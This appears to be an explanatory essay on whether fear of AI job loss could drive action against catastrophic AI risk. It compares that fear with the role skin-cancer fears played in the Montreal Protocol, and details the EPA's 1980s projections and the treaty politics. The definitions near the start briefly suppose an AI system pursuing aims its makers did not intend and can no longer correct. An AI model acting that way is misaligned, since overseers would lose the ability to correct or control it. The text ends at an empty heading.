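# Job loss as the personally felt threat from artificial intelligence

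## Why compare losing a job to AI with getting skin cancer from ozone loss?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which used to need a human mind, such as writing, programming or answering customers' questions. People worry that it will take jobs, and also that it could cause disasters for whole societies, up to and including human extinction. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 71% of American adults expect AI to mean fewer jobs in the country over the next twenty years. Most people find a lost job much easier to picture than extinction, and some of those who want governments to guard against the larger danger hope to draw on the fear of job loss. The history of the ozone layer seems to offer them a precedent. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that first limited and later all but ended production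 of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. One well-known explanation for its success is that ordinary people were afraid of skin cancer.

Ozone is a gas whose molecules have three oxygen atoms instead of the usual two. Most of it is in the stratosphere. If all the ozone in the atmosphere sank to the ground, it would form a layer only about three millimetres thick, according to *20 Questions and Answers*, a guide from the United Nations Environment Programme. This ozone absorbs most of the Sun's UV-B, ultraviolet light (280 to 315 nanometres) that can cause skin cancer and cataracts. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in spray cans and refrigerators for decades, hardly react with anything near the ground, so they drift up intact to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom then pulls one oxygen atom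 off an ozone molecule, forming chlorine monoxide (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂). When the chlorine monoxide reacts with a loose oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms join and the chlorine is free to start again (ClO + O → Cl + O₂). A single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before it bonds with some other gas. With less ozone, more UV-B reaches the surface, where it harms crops and aquatic life as well as human skin.

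On the AI side, *displacement* means the loss of existing or expected paid work because a machine or an AI system now does it. It covers a translator whose agency lets her go and a graduate who finds that firms no longer advertise the junior post she trained for. *Catastrophic risk* means the chance that AI causes mass death, a permanent loss of human control or comparable harm, with extinction as the extreme case. For example, people might use a capable system as a weapon, or the system might pursue aims that its makers did not intend and can no longer correct.

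### Solomon's three conditions

The account of ozone loss that best suits a comparison with AI comes from Susan Solomon, an atmospheric chemist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Solomon went to Antarctica in the 1980s to find out why about half the ozone above the continent was disappearing each spring. She traced the loss to clouds in the very cold air, which help turn chlorine into its destructive form. She has since taught and written about why societies manage to solve some environmental problems. She argues that a problem has to be perceptible and personal, and that people have to believe in practical solutions. Colley (2024) interviewed her about all three conditions in *What past environmental success can teach us about solving the climate crisis*.

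Ozone is invisible, but false-colour satellite images made the problem perceptible by showing the gap over Antarctica clearly enough for anyone to understand. Solving it was practical because much of the remedy was cheap and mundane. Solomon told Moritz (2019), in *How The Ozone Hole Can Help Us Communicate Climate Change*, that Americans could buy a roll-on deodorant instead of a spray, and that most people do not care what chemical is in the refrigerator as long as the food stays cold.

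Skin cancer met the remaining condition by making ozone loss personal. It also made the problem a little more perceptible, since most people understand sunburn, as Solomon points out in *Humanity healed the ozone hole* (Bagenstose, 2022). But no doctor could tell from a tumour whether thinner ozone had caused it, and fear of cancer did nothing to supply a substitute for CFCs. So even if job loss matched skin cancer perfectly, AI would meet only one of Solomon's three conditions.

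A threat is "personal" here if people can imagine it happening to them, even if it hasn't happened yet. In a lecture that MIT reported, Solomon recalled that the public took ozone loss seriously while it was still a hypothesis about the far future, well before the US Environmental Protection Agency projected how many extra skin cancers to expect. Cancer frightens people even when the odds are low, and Solomon doubts that telling them the odds does much to reassure them. Expecting to lose a job could in principle feel personal in the same way.

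The three conditions are a teacher's summary of cases, not a tested theory. When Colley asked where they came from, Solomon answered "My observations", and most of the cases in her book *Solvable* are successes. One that fits the conditions badly is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, in which governments agreed to phase down a family of refrigerant gases that had replaced CFCs and turned out to warm the climate. Solomon doubts there was much popular demand for it, but industry and environmental groups both wanted it, and better gases were available. A personal threat is therefore not always necessary, at least where governments already have a treaty to amend. It also doesn't seem to be enough. Solomon thinks heat waves and floods have already made climate change personal, and that the dispute is now about whether the solutions are practical.

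### The claim about jobs

The claim being tested is that job loss could lead people to support action on AI the way skin cancer led them to support action on ozone loss, because they can picture the harm happening to themselves or their household even though they find the larger danger hard to picture. This claim combines two arguments that writers on AI have mostly made separately.

In *The Crisis That United Humanity*, a September 2025 episode of the Center for Humane Technology's podcast Your Undivided Attention, the hosts applied Solomon's conditions from the ozone case to AI, with Solomon as their guest. One host complained that AI is "not personal enough to enough people". They discussed job loss, but the hosts suggested that the harm most likely to reach people in daily life was AI companions, the chatbots that some people treat as friends or partners. Solomon, who said she was no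 expert on AI, saw a different obstacle. She thought the chemical companies did not earn enough from CFCs to fight very hard for them, whereas AI companies expect to earn enormous amounts of money.

The other argument starts from jobs rather than ozone. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners gain little by talking about extinction, partly because people engage most readily with what they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. They recommend talking about jobs and children instead, to create public demand for measures against the wider risks. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and Its Discontents*, go further and look for a way to bring about a long-lasting ban on advanced AI research. They think rapid, widespread job displacement could lead labour movements in many countries to demand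 one. The workers would be defending their livelihoods, and protection against extinction would follow "incidentally", as Sterri and Skjelbred put it.

Whether any of this could work depends on four separate questions:

1. Do people feel job loss as a threat to themselves?
2. Does job loss have the same cause as the catastrophe?
3. Would the same measure reduce both?
4. Does worry about jobs raise support for that measure?

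Ozone passes the first three fairly easily, and this made the fourth much less important. AI may not.

The poll figure above does not establish that people feel job loss as a personal threat. McClain and Park asked about jobs in the United States, and someone can expect those to dwindle without fearing for her own. Worry can also become too private to have any political effect. Sterri and Skjelbred point out that if displacement is gradual, workers may each blame their own failure to keep their skills up and never see that they are victims of a common shock. This is why their strategy needs displacement to be fast.

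A felt harm and a catastrophic harm have *causal continuity* when they share a cause, so that more of the cause brings more of both. CFCs are a clear example, because each additional tonne thins the ozone layer and the extra UV-B falls on both skin and wheat. For AI, the obvious candidate for a shared cause is growing capability, since a system able to do most of a professional's work might also be harder to control. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* asserts that everyday anxieties about job loss "tie into" fears of losing control of AI and of gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose their influence over the world as machines take over what they used to do. That phrase could mean that the threats share a cause or only that they are similar. A chatbot could replace call-centre workers without being able to endanger anyone's life, and another system could help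 someone design a pathogen without putting anyone out of work.

Sterri and Skjelbred consider the objection that dangerous systems may exist in laboratories long before employers have installed enough AI to provoke a backlash. They reply that job losses will probably come first, because developers need enormous investment and investors will want to see products that sell. This seems reasonable, but it holds only while investors insist on revenue before paying for the next model.

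A *shared remedy* is a measure that reduces both harms. Phasing out CFCs was a shared remedy, but sunscreen was not, because it protects the person who wears it and does nothing for the ozone layer or the crops. Many responses to job loss are like sunscreen. Retraining or a basic income could make displacement easier to bear while leaving the most dangerous systems as dangerous as before. Sterri and Skjelbred recognise this problem and conclude that cushioning workers might prevent them from mobilising, so supporters of a ban may have to let automation hurt workers for a while. They concede that this is ethically dubious, and that mass unemployment could itself make catastrophe more likely, for example by strengthening authoritarian politics.

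How far the remedies overlap also depends on how one defines the harm. *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, a post on the Substack newsletter jesswhittles, treats human disempowerment as the ultimate danger. If the harm is that individuals lose their income, it is hard to say why some jobs should matter more than others. But if the harm is that humanity loses control of politics, the economy or infrastructure, there may be a case for reserving certain jobs in those fields for people. Such a rule could be a shared remedy, unlike retraining.

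### Salience, carry-over and crowding out

*Carry-over* occurs when worry about one harm raises support for measures against another. For example, a parent frightened by cars speeding past the school might come to support a traffic charge meant to reduce air pollution. Ozone policy hardly needed carry-over, because people who supported eliminating CFCs to protect their skin were also helping to protect crops, even if they had never thought about crops. Sterri and Skjelbred's ban would work in the same way. But if displaced workers want retraining, the claim depends entirely on carry-over, because fear for their jobs would have to lead them to support quite different measures against catastrophe.

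In *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a technology founder hopes for such a change of mind. The founder suggests that a parent who starts out worried about AI companions may come to understand why nobody can make these systems reliably safe for children, and then start to think about AI more broadly. The post cites Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. Public concern over the death of Molly Russell, to whom Instagram's algorithm had pushed harmful content, helped bring about the law, which now covers far more than the kind of material she saw. The example is encouraging, but it shows only that a law grew broader, and leaves open whether the parents who first pressed for action came to worry about anything new.

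An issue's *salience* is how high it ranks among the problems that people think about unprompted, or act and vote on. This is different from how worried they say they are when asked. Most people would agree that asbestos in old schools is worrying, but few would mention it if asked to name the country's biggest problems. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that elites and institutions largely determine policy on issues of low salience, whatever the public would prefer. They hope that concern about jobs will make AI as a whole more salient, giving politicians a reason to act on its other risks. The weakness of this plan is that a politician under pressure to do something about AI and jobs can respond with a jobs programme that leaves those other risks unaddressed.

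*Crowding out*, the opposite of carry-over, happens when worry about one harm reduces attention to another or support for measures against it. Leicht, in *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, written in early 2025, expects something similar in AI policy. He argues that labour questions tend to dominate any issue they touch, because voters notice when they or people close to them lose their jobs and parties have long experience of campaigning on employment. His example is the press conference for Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to invest $500 billion in computing. The speakers made sweeping predictions about what AI would do to science, but reporters repeatedly asked about jobs. One press conference is weak evidence for a forecast about years of politics. Carry-over and crowding out could also happen together, if job losses brought many new people into arguments about AI and then kept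 those arguments focused on wages and layoffs.

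## How did the US government project skin cancers from ozone loss in the 1980s?

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated in two stages how many skin cancers ozone loss might cause. *Assessing the Risks of Trace Gases That Can Modify the Stratosphere* (Hoffman, 1987) covered the science in eight volumes, including one on melanoma alone. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) then compared the costs and benefits of US rules for carrying out the Montreal Protocol. EPA concluded that, without controls, there would be nearly 179 million extra skin cancers and 3.7 million extra deaths among Americans born before 2075. Very little of this harm would have fallen on people alive at the time.

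### From CFC production to extra ultraviolet light

EPA began with a scenario in which no government further limited CFCs or halons, a related family of gases used in fire extinguishers. It assumed that use would grow until 2050 and then stay level. CFC use had tended to rise with national income, so EPA expected economic growth to keep increasing it. In a December 1987 draft, EPA had assumed growth of 2.5% a year in the United States. But American production of the two main CFCs rose by 11% and 14% between 1986 and 1987, so EPA raised the rate to 3.75% until 1992 and kept 2.5% after that. For China and India, it assumed 15% a year at first and 10% for the rest of the 1990s. On these assumptions, world use would rise from about one billion kilograms in 1986 to more than seven billion in 2050.

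EPA then estimated the effect on ozone with a simplified version of a one-dimensional model, which treats the atmosphere as a single column of air. It projected that average ozone would fall 1% below its 1985 level by 2000, 4.6% by 2025 and 15.7% by 2050. The projected loss reached 50% by 2075, and EPA capped it there because the data behind the simplified model went no further. Ozone would keep falling after 2050, even though CFC use would have stopped growing, because the gases last so long. More than a third of the CFC-12 released in a given year is still in the air 140 years later. The 1987 assessment found that the world would have to cut emissions of the two main CFCs by about 85% just to stop them from building up.

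EPA assumed that UV-B would increase more than in proportion to the loss of ozone. The exact ratio depends on how much weight each wavelength gets, since shorter wavelengths do far more harm. Light at 300 nanometres damages DNA about 300 times as much as light at 320. EPA used two sets of weights, one for damage to DNA and one for reddening of the skin.

### From ultraviolet light to cancer cases

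EPA considered three skin cancers separately. In the 1980s, Americans developed more than 400,000 basal cell and squamous cell carcinomas a year, and about 1% of patients died. Melanoma, a cancer of the skin's pigment cells, was rarer but much more dangerous, with about 25,000 cases and 5,000 deaths a year.

For each cancer EPA used the same formula:

rise in cases = (1 + rise in UV exposure)^b − 1

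Both rises are fractions, so 0.10 means 10%. The exponent *b*, which EPA called the biological amplification factor, is roughly the percentage increase in cases when exposure rises by 1%. With the DNA weights, EPA's middle estimates for squamous cell carcinoma were 2.03 for men and 2.22 for women. For basal cell carcinoma, they were 1.29 for men and 0.74 for women.

Suppose a man spends his whole life under an ozone layer 5% thinner than before, close to the loss EPA projected for 2025, and that each 1% of ozone lost adds a round 2% to harmful UV-B. His exposure is 10% higher, and since 1.10 to the power 2.03 is 1.21, his risk of squamous cell carcinoma rises by about 21%. With EPA's low and high values for *b*, one standard error below and above the middle value, the increases are 14% and 29%. The same extra UV-B raises the risk of basal cell carcinoma by about 13% for men and 7% for women.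 If each 1% of ozone lost added only 1% to UV-B, the man's squamous cell risk would rise by about 10%.

The exponent matters much more when the ozone loss is large. If exposure doubles, squamous cell cancers in men roughly quadruple, while basal cell cancers in women go up by only about two-thirds.

To turn percentages into cases, EPA divided the white population by sex, age and three bands of latitude. It assumed nobody else would be affected. It also treated the damage as cumulative, so the largest projected increases were among people born later, who would live under thin ozone from childhood.

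### The totals

The table gives EPA's results for Americans born before 2075 if no controls were in place.

| Cancer | Cases expected without ozone loss | Extra cases from ozone loss | Extra deaths from ozone loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basal cell | 122.9 million | 91.5 million | 284,000 |
| Squamous cell | 37.0 million | 86.5 million | 3.2 million |
| Melanoma | 4.2 million | 0.9 million | 211,000 |

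Popular accounts often give about 150 million extra cases and more than 3 million deaths. These numbers are the right order of magnitude but lower than the final figures, perhaps because they come from an earlier version of the projection that assumed slower growth in CFC use. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, used the later figure of 178 million cases, which in EPA's analysis covers only basal and squamous cell cancers.

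EPA counted cancers in everyone born before 2075, including cancers that developed after that year. Since it assumed that nobody lived past 90, the count runs until 2165. An earlier EPA projection was much lower. In January 1987, *RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News #6*, an environmental newsletter, reported that EPA expected 40 million cases and 800,000 deaths over the next 88 years if current trends continued. The shorter period probably explains much of the difference, since the worst ozone loss in the later analysis comes after 2050.

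Only 3.5 million of the 178 million cases, or 2%, were in people alive when EPA did its calculations. Another 42.5 million were in people born before 2030, and 132 million were in people born between 2030 and 2074. EPA expected about 66,000 extra deaths in the first group. The risk to Americans alive at the time was therefore real but far smaller than the headline totals suggest, at roughly one extra cancer for every 67 people and one extra death for every 3,500.

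### What drove the totals

The projections depended most on growth in CFC use. When EPA assumed that countries froze CFC use at 1986 levels, the projected number of extra basal and squamous cell cancers fell from 178 million to 17 million. Under controls like those in the Montreal Protocol, it fell to 5 million. If the United States alone adopted those controls, the number would still be 123 million, because CFCs from every country mix in the same atmosphere.

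The 1987 assessment had considered a much wider range of scenarios. At one end, CFC use grew by 5% a year until 2050, and the projected result was over 200 million extra skin cancers among Americans. At the other, the world cut CFC use by 80% by 2010, and ozone increased slightly because rising methane and carbon dioxide offset some of the damage. In that scenario, Americans had about 6.5 million fewer skin cancers than if ozone had not changed. EPA put the statistical uncertainty at plus or minus 50%, not counting uncertainty about which scenario would occur.

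EPA also assumed that people would not respond by staying indoors or wearing hats. In its formula, exposure changes only with the amount of UV-B reaching the ground. This seems unrealistic if skin cancer becomes several times as common. It is even harder to believe that governments would do nothing as ozone fell by 15%. The totals are therefore best read as the damage that somebody had to prevent at some point. An estimate of the harm from waiting another five years, which the totals do not provide, would have been more useful to a politician deciding whether to act in 1987.

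Other choices lowered the estimate. EPA capped ozone loss at 50% and left out the Antarctic ozone hole, which its models had not predicted and could not explain. It also left out the March 1988 finding by a NASA-convened panel that the world had already lost more ozone than expected.

The medical evidence was weakest on the link between UV-B and melanoma. Laboratory researchers had not turned pigment cells cancerous with UV-B, so EPA relied on studies of human populations, including one that compared melanoma death rates across the United States with satellite-based estimates of ultraviolet exposure. Such comparisons cannot establish what causes the disease, because places with more sun may also differ in other ways, such as how people dress or spend their holidays. EPA thought each 1% increase in UV-B could raise melanoma cases by between 0.5% and 1%.

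But this uncertainty has little effect on the totals, because melanoma made up about 0.5% of the projected extra cases and 6% of the extra deaths. Excluding it would still leave 3.5 million extra deaths. Most of those were from squamous cell carcinoma, because it responds strongly to extra UV-B and because EPA assumed that it killed nearly 4% of patients, compared with 0.3% for basal cell carcinoma.

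### Putting a money value on the deaths

Reagan administration officials had access to figures like these while they argued over the treaty, but EPA had to convert them into dollars to compare benefits with costs. A group of skin cancer specialists helped EPA estimate the cost of treatment and lost work at about $4,000 for a basal cell cancer, $7,000 for a squamous cell cancer and $15,000 for a melanoma. EPA did not include the patients' pain and suffering in these estimates.

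EPA valued each death avoided at $3 million. This is the value of a "statistical life", which economists estimate from how much people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. EPA raised this value by about 1.7% a year, in line with average income, and discounted future benefits by 2% a year. The two rates almost cancel out, so a death avoided in 2075, ninety years after the base year of 1985, still counted for about $2.3 million.

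EPA estimated that controls like the Protocol's would bring benefits of $3.6 trillion and cost $21 billion if industry adapted quickly, or about $40 billion if it adapted slowly. Roughly 90% of the benefits came from avoided deaths from basal and squamous cell cancers. Of the assumptions EPA tested, the discount rate affected the result most. At a rate of 6% a year, the same death in 2075 would count for only about $70,000. Even at that rate, the cancer deaths avoided were worth about twelve times the cost of the controls.

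Damage to nature added little to these estimates. Even under the strictest controls, EPA valued the crops saved from ultraviolet light at no more than $28 billion and the fish at less than $7 billion. Yet the 1987 assessment had suggested that the greatest risks worldwide might be to plants, aquatic life and the immune system, about which scientists knew much less. Skin cancer dominated the estimate partly because EPA could count it. It was the easiest harm for economists to price and for people to picture.

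### Were the benefits overstated?

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, accuses EPA in *EPA's $32 Trillion Negligible Risk* of having "grossly overstated" the dangers of ozone loss and the benefits of preventing it. The institute is criticizing a later estimate of $8 trillion to $32 trillion, which EPA made for rules it issued in the early 1990s. According to the institute, that estimate assumed the rules would prevent a 10% fall in ozone. It is separate from EPA's 1988 figure of $3.6 trillion, but the methods seem related, since the top of the later range is four times the bottom, and in 1988 EPA also tried a value of $12 million per death, four times its usual figure.

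The institute points out that repeated studies have not found the predicted long-term increase in UV-B. This is a weak objection, because governments restricted CFCs before most of the predicted ozone loss could happen, so UV-B would have stayed roughly the same whether or not the warning was correct.

Measurements of ozone itself are more informative, and at first they showed greater losses than the models had predicted. In 1991, after new data came in, EPA projected 200,000 additional American deaths over the next half century, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Ozone Loss Figures Sharply Raised; 200,000 More Deaths Likely*. The 1988 analysis had projected only about 91,000 extra deaths under the Protocol, over the lifetimes of everyone born before 2075. EPA had therefore been too optimistic about the chemistry, at least in the short run. The ozone data do not confirm its assumption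 that CFC use would grow sevenfold, which nobody can now check.

The institute also says no clear evidence links ozone loss to rising rates of skin cancer. EPA inferred such a rise from the link between ultraviolet light and cancer, and never claimed to have observed one. For basal and squamous cell cancers, both laboratory work and studies of human populations supported that link.

The institute has a stronger case when it accuses EPA of inconsistency. Ground-level ozone damages the lungs, but it also blocks some UV-B. When EPA tightened its limit on ground-level ozone in 1997, critics argued that it should count the extra skin cancers, and in 1999 a federal court agreed that EPA had to consider them. Lutter and Gruenspecht's *Assessing Benefits of Ground-Level Ozone* (2001) describes a 1997 EPA calculation that put the extra cases at 696 a year. EPA called the method "well established",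 provided that everything else stayed the same, but later decided that the effect was too uncertain to justify a looser limit.

EPA's *Responses to Significant Comments on the 2001 Proposed Response to the Remand* (2002) defends this decision on the grounds that the studies its critics relied on were unpublished or preliminary. EPA adds that a proper estimate would need local information that nobody had, such as how people's activities affect their exposure to the sun. That standard is reasonable, but EPA did not apply it to its own work in 1988, when it assumed that behaviour would never change. But both sides are inconsistent. The institute says that the limit on ground-level ozone would cause thousands of skin cancers, and it is hard to believe that while dismissing the cancers from a much larger loss of ozone higher up.

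EPA's more recent estimates are larger than those of the 1980s. The agency now uses a computer model called the Atmospheric Health Effects Framework, which it revised in *Updating the Atmospheric Health Effects Framework Model* (2020). According to FOX Weather's *Ozone layer regulations will prevent 443 million cases of skin cancer*, EPA calculates that the Protocol and later controls will prevent 443 million cases among Americans born between 1890 and 2100, including about 11 million melanomas. The total is higher than the 1988 estimate partly because it includes people born in the last quarter of this century.

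The new figure is some evidence that the old one was not wildly inflated, since EPA has had three decades of better data to correct it. But it isn't an independent check, because EPA produced both figures and both compare the actual rules with a world that never adopts any. If governments would have acted eventually anyway, the benefit of acting in 1987 would probably be smaller than either figure.

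The same model can also produce very small numbers. NRDC, an American environmental group, published a former EPA risk assessor's declaration about methyl bromide, an ozone-destroying pesticide that some American users could still apply in 2005 under an exemption. The estimated toll of that year's exemption was 10 deaths and 2,000 non-fatal skin cancers. The added risk of dying was about 1 in 26 million for any one light-skinned American alive at the time.

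## Did fear of skin cancer bring about the controls on ozone-destroying chemicals?

Fear of skin cancer probably contributed more to the American ban on CFC sprays in 1978 than to the Montreal Protocol in 1987. By then, most of the CFCs Americans still used were in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and industrial solvents, which a worried shopper could not easily give up. The treaty came out of months of argument among officials, diplomats and chemical companies, in which cancer was often treated as a number of deaths with a dollar value.

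### From spray cans to a treaty

In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. Scientists had linked ozone loss with skin cancer only three years earlier, when one estimate was that each 1% of ozone lost would cause 7,000 more cases a year. The United States accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use, and spray cans were the largest use, according to *Of Montreal and Kyoto* by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007). It reports that after heavy press coverage, American shoppers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, even though an executive at DuPont, the largest CFC producer, told senators that the hypothesis was "purely speculative".

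Regulators acted after shoppers did. NJIT's chronology, *Additional Dates of Interest*, records that Oregon banned CFC sprays in June 1975. In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences backed Rowland and Molina but advised the government to delay regulation. Two federal agencies still proposed a phase-out the next month. In 1977 Congress gave the EPA power over any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the ozone layer and endanger health, so the EPA did not have to prove that harm had already happened. The EPA banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and CFC production for aerosols fell by nearly 95%.

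Sunstein thinks people acted partly because skin cancer is easy to picture and partly because giving up spray cans was a small sacrifice. He bases this on how people generally respond to vivid risks, not on surveys of shoppers, so it is hard to know how many were thinking of cancer and how many of a damaged planet.

The alarm did not lead directly to further controls. Little happened in the first years after Ronald Reagan was elected in 1980, and in 1982 members of the American delegation to international talks said they would not have banned sprays in 1977 if they had known what they had since learned. According to a sceptical memo in the Reagan Library's files, Europe was still using CFCs in sprays, and America's lone action in the 1970s had not reduced emissions. From 1983 the United States asked other countries to ban sprays too, which would have cost Americans almost nothing.

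In 1985 scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957. The discovery of this "hole" transformed the negotiations, although the hole put hardly anyone at risk of skin cancer, since almost nobody lives there. In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by 1998.

These dates don't fit well with Solomon's account. She told Bagenstose that public concern about the ozone hole helped move regulators and industry to act. But Americans took the easy step of giving up their sprays about ten years before anyone knew of the hole, so the frightening image of it could not have prompted them.

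### Hats and sunglasses

In May 1987 Donald Hodel, Reagan's Interior Secretary, reportedly suggested another way to deal with the cancer risk. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Suggests Wearing Hats, Sunscreen Instead of Saving Ozone Layer*, he wanted the Domestic Policy Council, a cabinet committee, to consider a "public awareness" campaign urging people to wear hats, sunglasses and sun cream as one alternative to controlling CFCs. Environmental groups called it the "Ray-Ban Plan", and several demanded his resignation.

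What Hodel said is uncertain. His spokesman did not know the exact words but did not deny the gist, and TIME's *Don Hodel's Ray-Ban Plan* reported that Hodel retreated to calling it one of several options. *Ozone Diplomacy in the Reagan Administration*, a commentary on a newspaper cartoon about the affair, notes that he consistently denied making the remark.

The idea that people could wear hats and sunglasses was less silly than it sounded. If skin cancer was the main reason to act, anything that prevented it deserved consideration, and hats are cheap. EPA's projections assumed that nobody would cover up. David Doniger of NRDC replied that animals and crops "aren't going to wear hats and sunglasses". This is a good answer, but it relies on harms that most people did not feel personally. The Council of Economic Advisers, the president's own economists, had prepared a different answer for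 the same cabinet meeting. In notes in the Reagan Library's *05/20/1987 (2:00pm) Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), they argued that people place a high value on going outside without extensive sun protection, so having to cover up would itself be a large loss.

A personal harm can lead people to propose a private remedy, and they can fear the harm without understanding why that remedy is inadequate. Hodel's critics could easily ridicule him because a cow in sunglasses is an absurd image. A politician who offers retraining in response to job losses is unlikely to face the same ridicule.

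The ridicule ended the proposal. A White House official called it "not a serious option", and EPA publicly recommitted itself to a treaty. When the Domestic Policy Council sent Reagan a list of choices in June, none involved sun protection. But Hodel's department kept pushing for weaker controls. It wanted a 20% cut in CFCs to happen only if a majority of the treaty's members voted for it after a scientific review, and it opposed scheduling a further 30% cut. Reagan chose to make both cuts automatic unless two-thirds of members voted to stop them. The commentary on the cartoon suggests that such mockery probably influenced him, but its only real evidence is that the mockery came before his decision.

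### Why did Reagan choose the stronger treaty?

Sunstein's main explanation is that the treaty was a bargain for the United States and that officials knew it. In *Ozone Background Paper*, a memo from the Council of Economic Advisers, Moore (1987) used EPA's risk assessment to estimate that a freeze and a 20% cut would prevent 992,900 American deaths from skin cancer. Moore valued preventing these deaths at about $1.3 trillion and put the cost of the controls at no more than $13 billion. The council's economists were not natural allies of EPA, and in their talking points for a meeting with Reagan they compared environmentalists to the boy who cried wolf, but said the data had persuaded the council (Council of Economic Advisers, *Domestic Policy Council with the President Stratospheric Ozone*, 1987). Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later called the economists' study "a major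 break".

This explanation overlaps with the one about cancer, since preventing skin cancer deaths was the only benefit Moore priced. But an economist can include deaths expected in 2070 in such an estimate whether or not people in 1987 feared them.

The study also did not create the American position, though it may have saved it. The State Department had set out the American aims, including eventual cuts of as much as 95%, in November 1986, six months before Moore's memo. The study gave much less support to the most disputed provision, the further 30% cut. By Moore's figures, that cut would prevent 78,700 deaths, about 7% of the total, and he thought it could wait for another review. EPA's own comparison of costs and benefits, which Sunstein also cites, came after governments had signed the treaty.

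In *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, Grundmann (2012) rejects Sunstein's account altogether. He argues that a coalition of scientists and officials at EPA, NASA and the State Department won a strong treaty despite Reagan's long resistance. He seems right about who began the push, but by June 1987 Reagan was overruling members of his cabinet to support it.

On 18 June Reagan wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers", but by 24 June he had initialled every option that both EPA and the State Department wanted. Nobody knows quite why. The National Security Archive (2024), which published many of the cabinet papers, credits the economists and George Shultz, the Secretary of State, who pressed for a decision. It also mentions that Reagan had skin cancers removed in 1985 and 1987, and that some scholars think this affected his interest in the treaty, which is possible but speculative.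 The White House deliberately did not publicise his decision, which would have been odd if he had meant to reassure a frightened public. Benedick thought the aim was to spare Hodel's side further embarrassment.

The possible outcome of a lawsuit probably mattered too. NRDC had sued EPA, and a court order required the agency to decide by 1 December 1987 whether to propose more rules under the Clean Air Act, which Congress had strengthened in 1977. Officials expected that if the treaty talks failed, Congress or the courts would make American companies cut CFCs while foreign competitors carried on, so a treaty appealed even to people who disliked regulation. This legal pressure is the clearest way the fears of the 1970s could have affected the decisions of 1987, because Congress had passed the ozone provisions while the alarm over spray cans was fresh.

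### Diplomats and substitutes

Benedick put more weight on American diplomacy. A State Department memo from May 1987, also in the National Security Archive's collection, reports that many countries had accepted the American position, mainly because of efforts by the department, the US Information Agency and EPA's head, Lee Thomas. The department was praising its own work, but negotiation explains features of the treaty that fear of cancer cannot. The 50% cut was a compromise between the 95% cut the Americans had proposed and the freeze the Europeans preferred. Negotiators also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join.

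Diplomats had an easier task because the chemical industry was changing its position. DuPont supported an international freeze in 1986, after making progress on substitutes. CFCs were not especially profitable, and the company could hope to sell their replacements around the world if other countries restricted CFCs too. Jehn, in a 2026 blog post on the treaty, says that producers backed a phase-out only after they had found substitutes. Sunstein is more cautious and thinks DuPont's reasons remain unclear but probably included its public image.

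Benedick (2005) told the Senate that the treaty had imposed "substantial short-term economic costs" to guard against "speculative future dangers". This describes what negotiators knew in 1987 better than what happened later, since the controls turned out cheaper than expected. Cheap substitutes do not rule out a role for public fear, because American producers began looking for them in the 1970s, when they faced worried customers and the first restrictions on sprays. DuPont's support for a freeze was also not enough to produce the final treaty, which required a much stronger 50% cut.

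### The same cancer, slower governments

Britain, France and Italy moved more slowly than the United States, which suggests that fear of skin cancer was not the main cause of the controls. Their people also faced a higher risk of skin cancer from thinner ozone, yet their governments led the European resistance to strict controls, and for years Europe relied largely on voluntary codes. Sunstein reports that the public in most European countries was fairly indifferent to ozone. Britain earned foreign exchange by exporting CFCs, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the largest producers. Companies warned that regulation could destroy tens of thousands of jobs, so worry about employment was an argument against protecting the ozone layer.

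Norway, Sweden and Finland, by contrast, acted early, which Jehn attributes to pressure from citizens who worried about health and the environment. Public concern seems to have mattered where it existed, but the risk of cancer did not reliably create it. Commercial interest does not fully explain how governments acted either, since the United States was the largest user of CFCs and still led the push for controls.

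By 1990 the European Community wanted to end CFC production by 2000, though Europeans had not suddenly become more vulnerable to the sun. ICI had seen that it could make money from substitutes. Grundmann adds that Green politicians had entered the German parliament and that other European governments had outmanoeuvred Britain. Better evidence that CFCs were to blame must have helped too.

Fear of skin cancer explains even less about why poorer countries joined, because the disease mainly threatens people with light skin. Negotiators gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and wealthier countries provided money to help them.

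### Why ozone was easier to understand than climate change

In *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000), the sociologist Sheldon Ungar offers a reason why the public took an interest in ozone loss. He observes that as specialists learn more, everyone else knows a smaller share of what there is to know, so people have to be selective. As Jehn summarises the argument, they take up a piece of science if it seems urgent, connects with something they already know, and helps them in conversation or daily life.

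Anyone who had seen the energy shields in *Star Trek* could easily picture the ozone hole as a hole in the Earth's shield, and news about it was useful to people who sunbathed. The greenhouse effect takes several minutes to explain, resembles nothing in popular films, and cannot be blamed with certainty for any one hot day. On this account, skin cancer made ozone loss relevant to daily life, but people understood it largely because they could picture a shield.

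Ungar's argument also bears on Hodel's proposal, because people bought fewer products containing CFCs as well as more sun protection. Taking precautions for themselves did not stop them from supporting a wider remedy. But people can understand the image of an ozone hole and still misunderstand what it causes. Meira Cartea (2016), in *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?*, reports that eight in ten Spaniards think the hole is the key physical cause of climate change. Ungar's comparison also cannot show how much public understanding mattered to policy, since climate change would have been far more expensive to solve even if everyone had understood it.

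### How much can fear explain?

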